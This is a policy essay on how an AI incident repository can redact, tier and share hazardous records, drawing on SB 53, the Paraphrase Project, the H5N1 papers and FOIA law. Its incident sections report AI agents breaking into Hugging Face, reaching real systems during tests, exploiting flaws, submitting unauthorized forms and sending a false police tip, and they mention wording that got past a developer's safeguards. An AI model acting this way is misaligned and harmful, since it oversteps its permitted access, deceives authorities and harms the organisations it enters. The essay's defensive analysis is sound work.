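Expert summaries preserve the most meaning because an expert can explain how much an answer would help without repeating any of it. But writing them takes up scarce specialists' time, and the public has to trust a conclusion it can't test.

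Counts can be surprisingly informative. The main disclosure in the same Risk Report was that for eleven months Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models. The company reported that about 50,000 people had access, that the traffic came to about 133 million exchanges, and that an AI model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. From these figures, a reader who knows no biology can work out that staff read 92 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, or about 8%, and can ask whether that was enough.

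Small counts are less safe to publish. Suppose a repository reports nine incidents in a year, six of them cyberattacks and two frauds, and withholds the number for biological weapons. Any reader can subtract to find that there was one biological weapons incident. If only a handful of companies make models that could have caused it, the reader can come close to identifying the developer.

### Redaction rules in California law

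California requires developers to follow part of this procedure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) obliges large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must keep the unredacted information for five years and describe the character and justification of the redaction in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

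The duty to justify redactions is the most useful part, because readers should be able to tell from the justification whether a developer is protecting the public or its own business. The qualification is sensible too, since fully explaining a redaction can reveal what the developer removed. But the redaction clause doesn't require the developer to show anyone the full text, so a dishonest justification might go unnoticed. If a large developer publishes a non-compliant document, the state's Attorney General, and no one else, can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

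SB 53 sets no date for reviewing redactions, so one made to protect unpatched software could stay in place long after the patch. The five-year retention period is probably long enough for most software flaws but may be too short for biological details. The developer could lawfully destroy the unredacted text while the hazard was unchanged, and nobody could later check whether the redaction had been justified.

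These rules cover documents that developers publish. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Its reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The statute doesn't require fields for the method or the evidence, so many reports may contain little that needs cutting.

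From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the governor and the legislature a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Unlike a developer, the office has no duty to say that it has left something out. The statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly, so it is unclear whether either invented case would appear in the figures.

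### Disclosing how a test worked

Evaluation reports on chemical and biological risks raise the same problem as Case B, since a developer has to convince outsiders that it tested a model properly without giving them the dangerous material. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for this purpose, with 28 criteria in six categories and model examples of good reporting. Developers can also use it as a checklist. Many published reports say too little for a third party to vouch for the quality and rigour of the tests, and the criteria are meant to fix that.

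*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. It notes that several developers already share many details privately with selected bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, and argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

Much of the information those experts need is about the test itself, such as how many questions it contained, how the testers scored the answers, and how well human specialists did on the same questions. A developer can publish all of that without revealing any hazardous questions. A repository can likewise describe how experts reached the conclusions in their summaries without including the hazardous details. In Case B, the repository could give readers some basis for trusting the conclusion by adding which kinds of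 published sources the two biologists used for comparison and whether they reached their judgements separately.

### What real incident reports published and left out

Several public accounts describe the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) posted a first notice on 21 July and added dated updates to it on 29 July and 26 August, which lets readers see what the company knew and when. On 26 August it also published a short overview, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and a 37-page technical report.

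The technical report gives a detailed chronology and names the main software involved, JFrog's Artifactory, which supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI also reports that its agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private code repositories. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, almost two weeks before the main attack began, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A public entry should keep unflattering facts like this one, because a legislator could learn a lot from them and an attacker gains very little.

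OpenAI did not name one other service that its agents had exploited. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits code and the instructions that researchers gave the agents. The report does not quote the messages between agents either, although OpenAI's staff had already shown them at a security conference. Hugging Face's account, published four weeks earlier, included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

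A report that leaves out code can still be hazardous. In some passages, OpenAI names the functions that its agents abused and explains how the agents combined them, which puts those passages between the fourth and fifth rungs of the ladder. Whether such a passage is hazardous depends mainly on whether the flaws still exist. OpenAI told JFrog about one of the flaws on 6 July, seven weeks before publishing.

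METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the better model for marking cuts. OpenAI shared about 1,300 transcripts with the investigators and kept the right to redact any non-public information from what they published, except the general scope and terms of their work. Most of the cuts the report explains protect intellectual property. For example, OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. It added angle brackets where it was unsure what the original meant. In one agent's message, "[large remaining budget]" replaces a figure, so readers can still follow why another agent handed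 over its work.

The investigators also negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe the cuts. A statement on the report's first page says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. If the two sides had disagreed about how to describe an important cut, METR could have changed this statement to warn readers without revealing the missing text. A repository could put a similar statement at the top of every entry.

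The statement is only as reliable as the people who write it. METR acknowledged that it wanted developers to keep inviting outside investigators and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. An agency that depends on voluntary reports would face similar pressure.

Anthropic's reports disclose less about victims. In July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet. It named Irregular, the testing partner whose environment was involved. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* reported that Anthropic had not named the three organisations its models had entered.

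That incident also has an entry in a public repository run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The two-sentence summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the date, system, harm, cause and remedy, but leaves out the method and the evidence. A legislator could use it, but an engineer would learn little except that someone had misconfigured a test environment. The page labels the summary as AI-generated, which is another reason to want a human check before a repository applies this approach to hazardous records.

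The outside bodies that Anthropic left unnamed in October included federal, state and local agencies. Business Standard reported that the model's behaviours included using basic software flaws to run commands and submitting forms it should not have submitted. These two behaviours call for different treatment, because naming an agency with an unfixed flaw shows attackers where to look, while naming an agency that received one of these forms usually reveals no weakness.

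When Anthropic reported that a Claude model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide, it described the recipient only as a local police department. The Philadelphia police identified themselves the same day, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. They dated the tip to 18 July and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Residents of the city had good reason to hear that criticism, which became public along with the department's name.

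### The mosaic effect

The Philadelphia case also shows that whoever writes a redacted report has little control over other sources. Anyone can compare two accounts of an event and use each to fill gaps in the other, which is a simple form of the mosaic effect.

An attacker can work out a withheld detail from one report, but a searchable repository makes this much easier because entries can be combined. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two entries concern the same unpatched flaw and neither names the software. In the first, the victim is a hospital, and 40 server products are common in hospitals. In the second, the victim is a shipping company, and 50 products are common in shipping companies. If only three products are common in both, an attacker who reads both entries has three products to examine. Neither editor made an obvious mistake, because each entry alone left at least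 40 candidates.

The number of possible combinations of entries also grows faster than the collection. Ten entries form 45 pairs, while 1,000 entries form 499,500. No editor can check them all, but standard fields make it easy for a reader to search for entries that share a developer, a month or a type of software. An AI agent can compare the results with news stories, job advertisements and lists of software updates.

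Changes to entries also leak information. If a repository lifts a restriction on the day a patch appears, anyone who saved the earlier version can connect the restriction to the patch. That link may be harmless by then, but if the editor keeps a second entry about related software restricted, the reader has a good idea of what that entry concerns.

Editors can weaken the effect by dating incidents by quarter instead of by day and by publishing changes in batches on fixed dates. They can also check each new entry against existing ones that share a system, a victim's industry or a type of software. Each of these measures makes the collection less useful for honest research, so the repository should apply them only to hazardous records, which are a minority.

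SB 53 shows how hard it is to write a law that accounts for the combining of scattered public facts. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. It is unclear whether facts scattered across many textbooks would count as substantially similar to the Case B transcript, which organises them.

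### The Pentagon's removal of its test reports

On 30 July 2026 Amy Henninger, the head of the Pentagon's weapons testing office, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The reports often described where weapons performed badly or were hard to maintain. Readers now need a military identity card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check. The Pentagon made the mosaic argument for the whole archive, saying that adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

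Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that hiding reports of weapons malfunctions could get service members killed and waste billions of dollars. She also recalled that Henninger had promised at her nomination hearing to keep the public informed "to the maximum extent possible". Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that, as he read them, a 1983 law requires the testing office to issue unclassified annual reports without distribution restrictions, and a 2011 law requires the department to post them online. He could not see how the Pentagon could get around these laws without Congress.

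The department's reasoning is plausible but incomplete. An adversary who reads all 25 reports together might well benefit from learning of a faulty sensor in one year and a shortage of spare parts in another, and such reading takes little effort with AI. But the same argument would justify withholding almost any large archive, unless officials can say which details combine and what they would reveal. If they can, they might withhold those details and leave the rest online.

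Removing information after publication also protects less than withholding it from the start. The reports had been on a public website for years, and a foreign intelligence service interested in American weapons has probably kept copies. The people most likely to lose access are journalists, researchers and citizens who had not downloaded them. When officials briefly took the reports down after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they still gave printed copies to news organisations.

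The critics were more suspicious because the testing office had shrunk from 126 staff to 30 and lost oversight of 90 programmes. Earlier in the year, other defence officials had also blocked the public release of a yearly report on the F-35 fighter by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. These facts don't prove that the security reason was a pretext. But with the whole archive offline, the public can't judge how much of the material is hazardous and how much is merely embarrassing. It might have been able to if the Pentagon had redacted individual passages and given a reason for each.

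## Giving different readers different levels of access

The Pentagon used a single test to control access to 25 years of reports, which was whether the reader had a military identity card. A repository that used this test for Case A would shut out the software maker, who has to write the patch, and let in thousands of officials who have no use for the agent's commands.

Tiered access gives each group of approved readers only the part of a record it needs. An editor sorts the restricted file into levels by hazard, and the repository decides which groups may read each level. The repository also needs a way to check who is asking, a committee to rule on access requests, an agreement for readers to sign, a log of what they open, an appeals process for people it refuses, and a rule for moving material to a lower level. Few organisations have built all of this for hazardous information, and one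 of the best documented attempts comes from biology.

### The Paraphrase Project

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens. Horvitz and Wittmann found that freely available AI tools could rewrite a toxin's sequence so that the software no longer recognised it. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council came to the workshop with their paper and told them they probably didn't want to distribute it.

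The researchers kept the weakness in the screening software confidential and spent ten months working with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and the software's makers. They extended the test to 72 proteins and developed patches. In about July 2024 they told the industry's international consortium about the weakness and the patches at the same time. A preprint followed in December. The full account, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Science in October 2025. The Tech reported that the patched software caught almost all of the potentially hazardous sequences. Nobody had made any of the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

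After the patches, the team still had to decide what to publish. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz explains that a malicious reader could have exploited the paper's account of its methods and of how the screening failed. The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others urged restraint.

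The journal *Science* also needed the results to be reproducible. The Tech reports that it rejected the first submission because the description of the study was too vague. Horvitz gives a milder account on Microsoft Research's podcast *Ideas* (2025), recalling that the peer reviewers asked for some of the withheld details. Either way, the authors couldn't just leave the details out, so they proposed that an outside body hold them and share them on request. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

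The outside body is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) launched in February 2024. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, described three tiers on the podcast. One contains the rewritten sequences, which would spare an attacker the work of generating them. The next adds a record of which sequences the screening software caught. The most sensitive contains the code for the whole process. To sort the material, the authors asked what harm someone could do with each item and whether publishing it would change the risk at all, which is in effect the marginal uplift test. Alexanian said this comparison also let them publish more, and the Science paper contains a lot of information that the preprint left out.

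Applicants for the restricted material must give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved readers then sign a usage agreement tailored to their case, which includes a promise not to share the material. Alexanian described the review as a question "not of what gets you in but what gets you out", meaning the reviewers expect to approve most people and look for reasons to refuse. Applicants without an institution can explain why, and anyone refused gets the reasons and an invitation to reply.

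Horvitz's team also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review in perpetuity, modelled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer do the work. A government repository would need similar arrangements for the answers in Case B, which could remain dangerous after the agency holding them no longer exists.

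The weak point is that IBBIS isn't a wholly neutral judge of who may check the work, because Alexanian is an author of the paper and the money came from her co-authors' side. There also seem to be no public figures on how many people have asked for access or how many IBBIS has approved. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the presumption of approval works in practice. A repository could publish these numbers every year at almost no risk.

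A repository can reasonably approve requests for the Paraphrase material by default, partly because the screening companies already had their patches. Doing the same for the answers in Case B would be reckless because no patch exists, so applicants should have to show that a specific piece of defensive work can't proceed without those answers.

### Checking readers and deciding requests

Some US government archives already carry out most of these steps to protect patients' privacy. ImmPort, an immunology archive, leaves most of its studies open to any registered user. For the rest, a linked service verifies the applicant's identity, reviews the request and has the applicant sign a data use agreement before any download. *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access*, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), sets similar rules for software developers who work on NIH's restricted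 archives. The developer's institution must certify that the description of the work is truthful, and a committee grants access for two years. The expiry date is useful because people change jobs and projects end.

Verifying a reader's identity is much easier than verifying their intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone almost any committee would have approved. Vetting keeps out strangers and makes approved readers easier to trace, but a repository still has to limit what each one can take away.

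Vetting is also slow. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted search terms or sequences on a platform of biological AI models, says reviews may take up to 30 days. In June 2026, PhysioNet's *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* warned users of a medical data archive of significant delays because of staffing changes in one research group. Hospitals running the vulnerable software in Case A can't wait a month. The repository should approve likely defenders before any incident and keep individual review for researchers, whose work is usually less urgent.

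Applicants also need protection from a slow or biased committee. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that NIH committees can take months over requests for genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seemed arbitrary or aimed at research the committee disliked, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues want a guaranteed response time and an appeal to a neutral body. IBBIS gives applicants reasons and a chance to reply, but the reply goes to IBBIS itself. In a government repository, the appeal should go to someone outside the agency, because a researcher may want the file in order to show that the agency made a mistake.

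After approving readers, the repository's operators have to monitor what they do. Bloomfield and colleagues describe tamper-proof logs of who opened what, limits on how much one user can download, and software that flags odd behaviour, such as a surge in downloads shortly before someone leaves a job. They also suggest planting decoys, which are false records that a legitimate reader would have no reason to open. In an incident repository, a decoy would have to be obviously useless to defenders, or they might waste time studying it.

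Readers can work with the most hazardous material in what the same researchers call a trusted research environment. They run their own programs on the data there, and staff check the results before anything leaves. OpenSAFELY, a platform for English health records, works roughly this way. In Case B, a biologist could read the transcript on a repository computer with no internet connection and leave with only a written assessment. This would prevent copying, but the biologist would still remember what they read.

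### Sorting material into levels

A scheme with too few levels restricts harmless material. FABBS (2026), a federation of scientific associations, raised this objection when NIH proposed new rules for controlled data. NIH had based its draft on existing national security rules and treated every type of data alike, including data with names removed. FABBS argued that few of its datasets posed a national security threat and asked for tiers that matched the risk.

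Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting newly produced pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI model could learn from it. Data with higher risk would have more controls.

| Level | What an AI model could learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the list of concerns; the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
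| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users only |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | How altered viruses become more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance and the strictest monitoring |

The case for restricting data depends on evidence that models do worse without it. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two models whose developers left out data on viruses. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, a model of genomes, was poor at predicting how changes to a human virus would affect its fitness. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting withheld viral sequences and at recognising variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity.

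The additional training shows that withholding data has an effect, but that anyone who obtains the data can at least partly reverse that effect. The skill that returned also has defensive uses, because vaccine makers want to know which variants will escape immunity. The evidence is early and covers only a few models. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the experimental measurements that their higher levels restrict. They also acknowledge that the levels would need revision if this approach became good enough.

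An incident repository holds accounts of events, so these results don't apply to it directly. But a large collection of transcripts could also be used to train a model, for example one that writes requests to get past safeguards. A repository might let a researcher read 50 restricted transcripts but refuse a download of 5,000, even if each transcript on its own would have the same access level.

Editors also need to lower restrictions when circumstances change. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing the data in real time would then be very beneficial. When editors set an access level, they should record what would trigger lowering it, such as the patch in Case A, or nobody may remember to check for it.

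### Who would see what in Cases A and B

The table shows one way to divide the two records. The Case A column applies before the patch.

| Reader | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The public entry | The public entry |
| Whoever can repair the weakness | The software maker: the flaw, the commands and the relevant logs | Developer B and other developers: the wording that got past the safeguards |
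| Others who need to protect themselves or the public | Organisations running the software: its name and temporary precautions | DNA companies: the kind of order to examine more closely, if the answers point to one |
| Approved outside researchers | The agent's behaviour in the test environment, without the flaw | The wording, and the experts' assessment of the answers |
| Named government specialists | Everything | Everything, on the repository's own computers |

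No outside group gets the complete record. A researcher studying how AI agents escape from tests can work without the details of the flaw in someone else's server software, and a developer repairing a safeguard usually doesn't need the biological information that the safeguard failed to block. The developer does need a description of the topic to check whether its new filter is too narrow.

The number of readers matters as well as their quality. If each reader has a probability p of leaking a file, and they act independently, the probability that at least one of n readers leaks it is

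1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, the chance that any one reader leaks the details, is one in 1,000 (an invented figure). The chance of a leak is then about 1% with ten readers, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. In the hypothetical figures used earlier, publishing adds $40 million of harm in Case A before the patch and $100 million in Case B. If a leak does as much damage as publication, each of the first few readers adds about $40,000 of expected harm in Case A and $100,000 in Case B. The repository should admit another reader only if it expects the benefit to exceed that harm.

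The software maker easily passes this test. Sending the full description of the flaw to a thousand organisations that run the software would add about $25 million of expected harm in total, and most of them couldn't repair it anyway. Their warning should therefore contain only what they need to protect themselves. Even the name of the software narrows an attacker's search, so the repository should send the warning as close to the patch's release as it can, unless attacks have already begun.

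Beal, who worked on the Paraphrase Project's screening software, suggested first telling people who could repeat the experiment within a few hours. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* recounts that his team considered these people close enough to the problem to include. There was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them", he said. The rule makes sense for limiting marginal uplift, since such people gain little from the details. But it considers only what someone could do without help, so a hostile expert would qualify. It also leaves out a hospital administrator who could never repeat the experiment but still needs a warning.

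### Warning defenders before the public

The US clearinghouse that O’Brien and colleagues proposed would pass such warnings on. Finders, such as developers, contracted testers and independent researchers, would report any dangerous capability they discover to a coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator would judge how serious it is and alert defenders, which include government agencies, AI companies and others who can reduce the harm, such as DNA companies.

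In one hypothetical scenario, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to a coordinator, which passes the report to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA confirms the result and informs the National Security Council. Government agencies then use the model to find weaknesses in power and water systems so that operators can repair them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model but achieves little with it.

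Keeping a capability from the public helps only while attackers don't know about it or can't get a model that has it. A careless social media post could reveal the capability, and theft of the model would give attackers access to it. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that more outside testers would find more problems, but that each tester could also reveal one. They suggest rewarding testers who report privately, and warn that people who find problems but have no trusted place to report them may go straight to the public.

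The June 2024 proposal relied on an executive order from President Biden for its definition of a dangerous capability and for an existing duty to report some test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation damaged the design less than it might have, because O'Brien and colleagues already doubted that the order's legal basis could support a permanent reporting system and had asked Congress for a stronger one, which Congress has not passed. The roles of finder, coordinator and defender could work under any law, but a new system would need its own definition of a dangerous capability and its own authority to collect reports.

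Computer security teams already mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of such teams. Red means only the individual recipients may see the message. Amber allows them to share it with people in their organisation and its clients who need to know, and a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. Green allows sharing within a wider professional community, and clear sets no limit. In Case A, strict amber would suit the message to the software maker, because red would prevent the engineer who received it from showing it to the colleagues writing the patch. Red would suit the transcript in Case B. The labels are quick to use and widely understood, but they aren't legally binding unless a contract or statute makes them so. Someone who ignores one may still lose the sender's trust.

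MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, opened a channel for reporting AI incidents in October 2024. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE considers contributors for membership of a group that receives protected, anonymised data about other incidents. This gives companies a reason to report. But submitting a report is weak evidence of good intentions, so MITRE still has to check the group's members.

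In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. This channel could carry the wording from Case B to other large developers within hours, but it wouldn't by itself reach a small developer, a DNA company or a hospital. Before the agreement existed, O'Brien and colleagues had noted that non-members could be left out, and that companies feared sharing test results would leak trade secrets or break competition law. A government clearinghouse could reach member companies through the Forum but would need other ways to reach everyone else.

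### Why the H5N1 plan failed

The Paraphrase scheme at least got a paper published. A larger plan for restricted access to biological research had failed 13 years earlier.

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted their papers to Science and Nature. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The government would arrange for researchers and health officials with a legitimate need to receive those details.

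No system existed for sharing the withheld parts of the two papers, and nobody managed to build one in time. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 experts, many of them flu researchers, to Geneva. They concluded that such a system would be hard to create quickly because of the national and international laws involved. Nobody had settled who would hold the details or on what terms they would release them. The group judged redaction unworkable for these papers, given how urgently health agencies needed the results, and favoured full publication after a delay.

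Many of the readers who needed the details were abroad. Countries with H5N1 in their poultry wanted to know which mutations to watch for, and global flu surveillance depended on those countries continuing to share their virus samples. Anyone drawing up an American list of approved readers would have needed to include these foreign readers or explain why they were left out. Export law made including them harder. US export rules largely exempt research intended for publication, so details withheld from a paper could lose the exemption and need a licence before a foreign scientist saw them. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence even to send his revised paper to Science.

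The advisory board met again at the end of March. The authors had revised and clarified their papers, and officials had given the board new information about the risks and benefits. The board supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared within three months. The plan therefore failed partly because the system was missing and partly because the board changed its mind about the hazard. But without the system, the board had only a poor choice between publishing everything and keeping the details from people who needed them.

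Paraphrase had easier conditions: almost two years, one small collection of material, a willing host and money. The people who most needed a warning had also received it before the paper came out. A government repository should set up its committee, agreements and list of foreign readers while it has no urgent case. It could agree with a few allied governments in advance that each will vet its own applicants, although a weak check in one country would then expose files from all of them. Security clearances could also be used for government staff, but they exclude most foreign scientists and many of the engineers in Case A.

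Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the board's recommendation. By then the idea was public and colleagues in the field knew roughly how he had done it. Tiered access protects only information that hasn't already spread, so a repository should ask every reporter at the start who else has seen the material.

### The breach of CISA's chemical security system

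Intruders can still steal files from a system that vets every reader. CISA, which would receive the cyber warnings in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, ran an online tool in which chemical plants reported their hazardous stocks and how they protected them. Intruders broke into the tool between 23 and 26 January 2024 through a flaw in Ivanti remote-access equipment. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti products.

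CISA notified the plants in June. It said that the intruders might have had access to the plants' lists of dangerous chemicals, vulnerability assessments, security plans and user accounts, as well as personal details that plants had submitted for the government to check against a list of suspected terrorists. It said that the data was encrypted and that it had found no evidence of copying. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't prove that nothing was copied.

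The tool gathered information that an attacker would otherwise have had to learn plant by plant. An incident repository would do the same for AI. If it holds 200 files like the one on Case A, each containing an unpatched flaw, a single intrusion could expose all 200, however carefully the committee had vetted each reader. The leak formula above doesn't capture this risk, because it assumes each leak involves one reader and one file.

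Legal authority for the chemical security programme had lapsed in July 2023, six months before the intrusion, but the records were still there. The repository can reduce this risk by deleting what it no longer needs, but it also has to keep unaltered records so that later reviewers can check its redactions. Moving old files to storage with no network connection would reduce their exposure while preserving them for review. Each access level should have its own encryption keys, so that someone who steals a researcher's password can't open the material reserved for government specialists.

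A repository can't leak hazardous details it never collects. O'Brien and colleagues advise the coordinator to take only the minimum it needs to judge a report and send it to the right defenders. In Case B, the repository could hold the two biologists' assessment and leave the transcript with the developer, which already has it. But the developer would then control the main evidence of its own failure. A hash commitment, a short code computed from the transcript and published at the time of the report, would later show whether anyone had changed the transcript, but it couldn't restore a deleted one. For a file this important, a second copy in an offline government vault is probably worth the added risk of theft.

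## Classification and other legal grounds for secrecy

A restricted file also needs protection from public records requests. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a US federal agency for its records. The agency must normally answer within 20 working days, and it can refuse only if one of nine exemptions applies. A requester can challenge a refusal in court, where the agency must prove that the exemption applies. A clearinghouse that promised secrecy without a legal ground could lose such a case, and once it had released a file to one requester, it would have difficulty refusing others.

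The US government has four main instruments for keeping information from the public. The table lists them from the least strict to the strictest.

| Instrument | Who decides | Who may read | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA exemption | The agency, subject to a court | Anyone the agency chooses | No fixed limit | The agency releases the record, or a court orders it to |
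| Controlled unclassified information | The agency, under an existing law, regulation or government-wide policy | Anyone with a lawful government purpose | No fixed limit | The agency lifts the marking |
| Classification | An official with authority from the president | People with a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know | Until a set date or event, usually within 25 years | The date or event arrives, or an official declassifies the information earlier |
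| Restricted Data | Congress, through a definition in a statute | People with a nuclear clearance or its equivalent and a need to know | No limit | The Energy Department removes the information from the category |

### Exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act

Until 2011, Exemption 2 gave agencies a good basis for withholding hazardous details. It covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency", but for 30 years many courts read it to include any mainly internal record that could help someone break the law.

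The Supreme Court rejected that reading in Milner v. Department of the Navy (2011). Glen Milner, a Puget Sound resident, asked for data and maps showing how far an explosion at a naval ammunition depot would reach. The Navy refused because the maps might help an attacker. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that Exemption 2 covers only personnel matters, such as hiring and pay. It accepted that the Navy might have good reasons for secrecy, but said the Navy should look to other exemptions, classify the information or ask Congress for a new law.

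Before the end of the year, Congress passed a law that lets the defence secretary withhold security information about military infrastructure, including information about explosives, after finding in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for secrecy. Congress could write a similar test for AI incidents, which would work much like the publication inequality.

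The remaining exemptions cover some details of the two invented cases better than others. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so it probably covers the details of Developer A's test environment and the victim's server logs. It is less clear whether it covers a flaw in another company's software. It almost certainly doesn't cover the biology in Case B, because that isn't a commercial secret.

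Exemption 7 lets an agency withhold records compiled for law enforcement if their release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or safety. The answers in Case B fit the safety condition well, but they may not meet the law enforcement one. An FBI file on the user would qualify, but records in a repository meant to help engineers learn from failures might not, although Justice Samuel Alito argued in Milner that law enforcement also includes preventing crime.

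Exemption 3 covers anything that another federal statute protects. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, for example, protects security information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about systems such as power grids. The company in Case A might be able to use the act if it runs such a system, but the act was not written for a chat model's advice on biology. Without a statute for AI incidents, the agency might have to classify the answers in Case B to withhold them.

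Even where an exemption applies, the agency must release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt ones. Since 2016 it may withhold the exempt parts only if it expects some specific harm from release or another law forbids disclosure. Both rules favour the statement-by-statement editing that a public entry requires. They also mean that a refusal need not be final. Someone who is refused the description of the flaw in Case A before the patch may succeed with the same request a year later.

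### Controlled unclassified information

Agencies hold much sensitive information that is not secret enough to classify. They used to label it in many ways, such as "sensitive but unclassified" or "for official use only". In 2010, President Obama's Executive Order 13556 replaced these labels with a single category, controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI includes social security numbers and information that could expose weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

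The CUI marking governs how people handle a document inside the government and at its contractors. It isn't a FOIA exemption, so an agency that receives a request still needs an exemption to withhold the document. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes the Pentagon's request that Congress let the defence secretary withhold the department's CUI from requesters. This power would close the gap that Milner left, but it would also cover many records that pose little danger.

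CUI is still useful to a clearinghouse because people can read it without a security clearance. An engineer at the software maker in Case A could receive a marked description of the flaw if the agency had a legal basis for marking and sharing the file. But contractors complain that the category is vague. One industry source told Starks that agencies don't always mark the information clearly and that many companies don't know exactly what counts as CUI.

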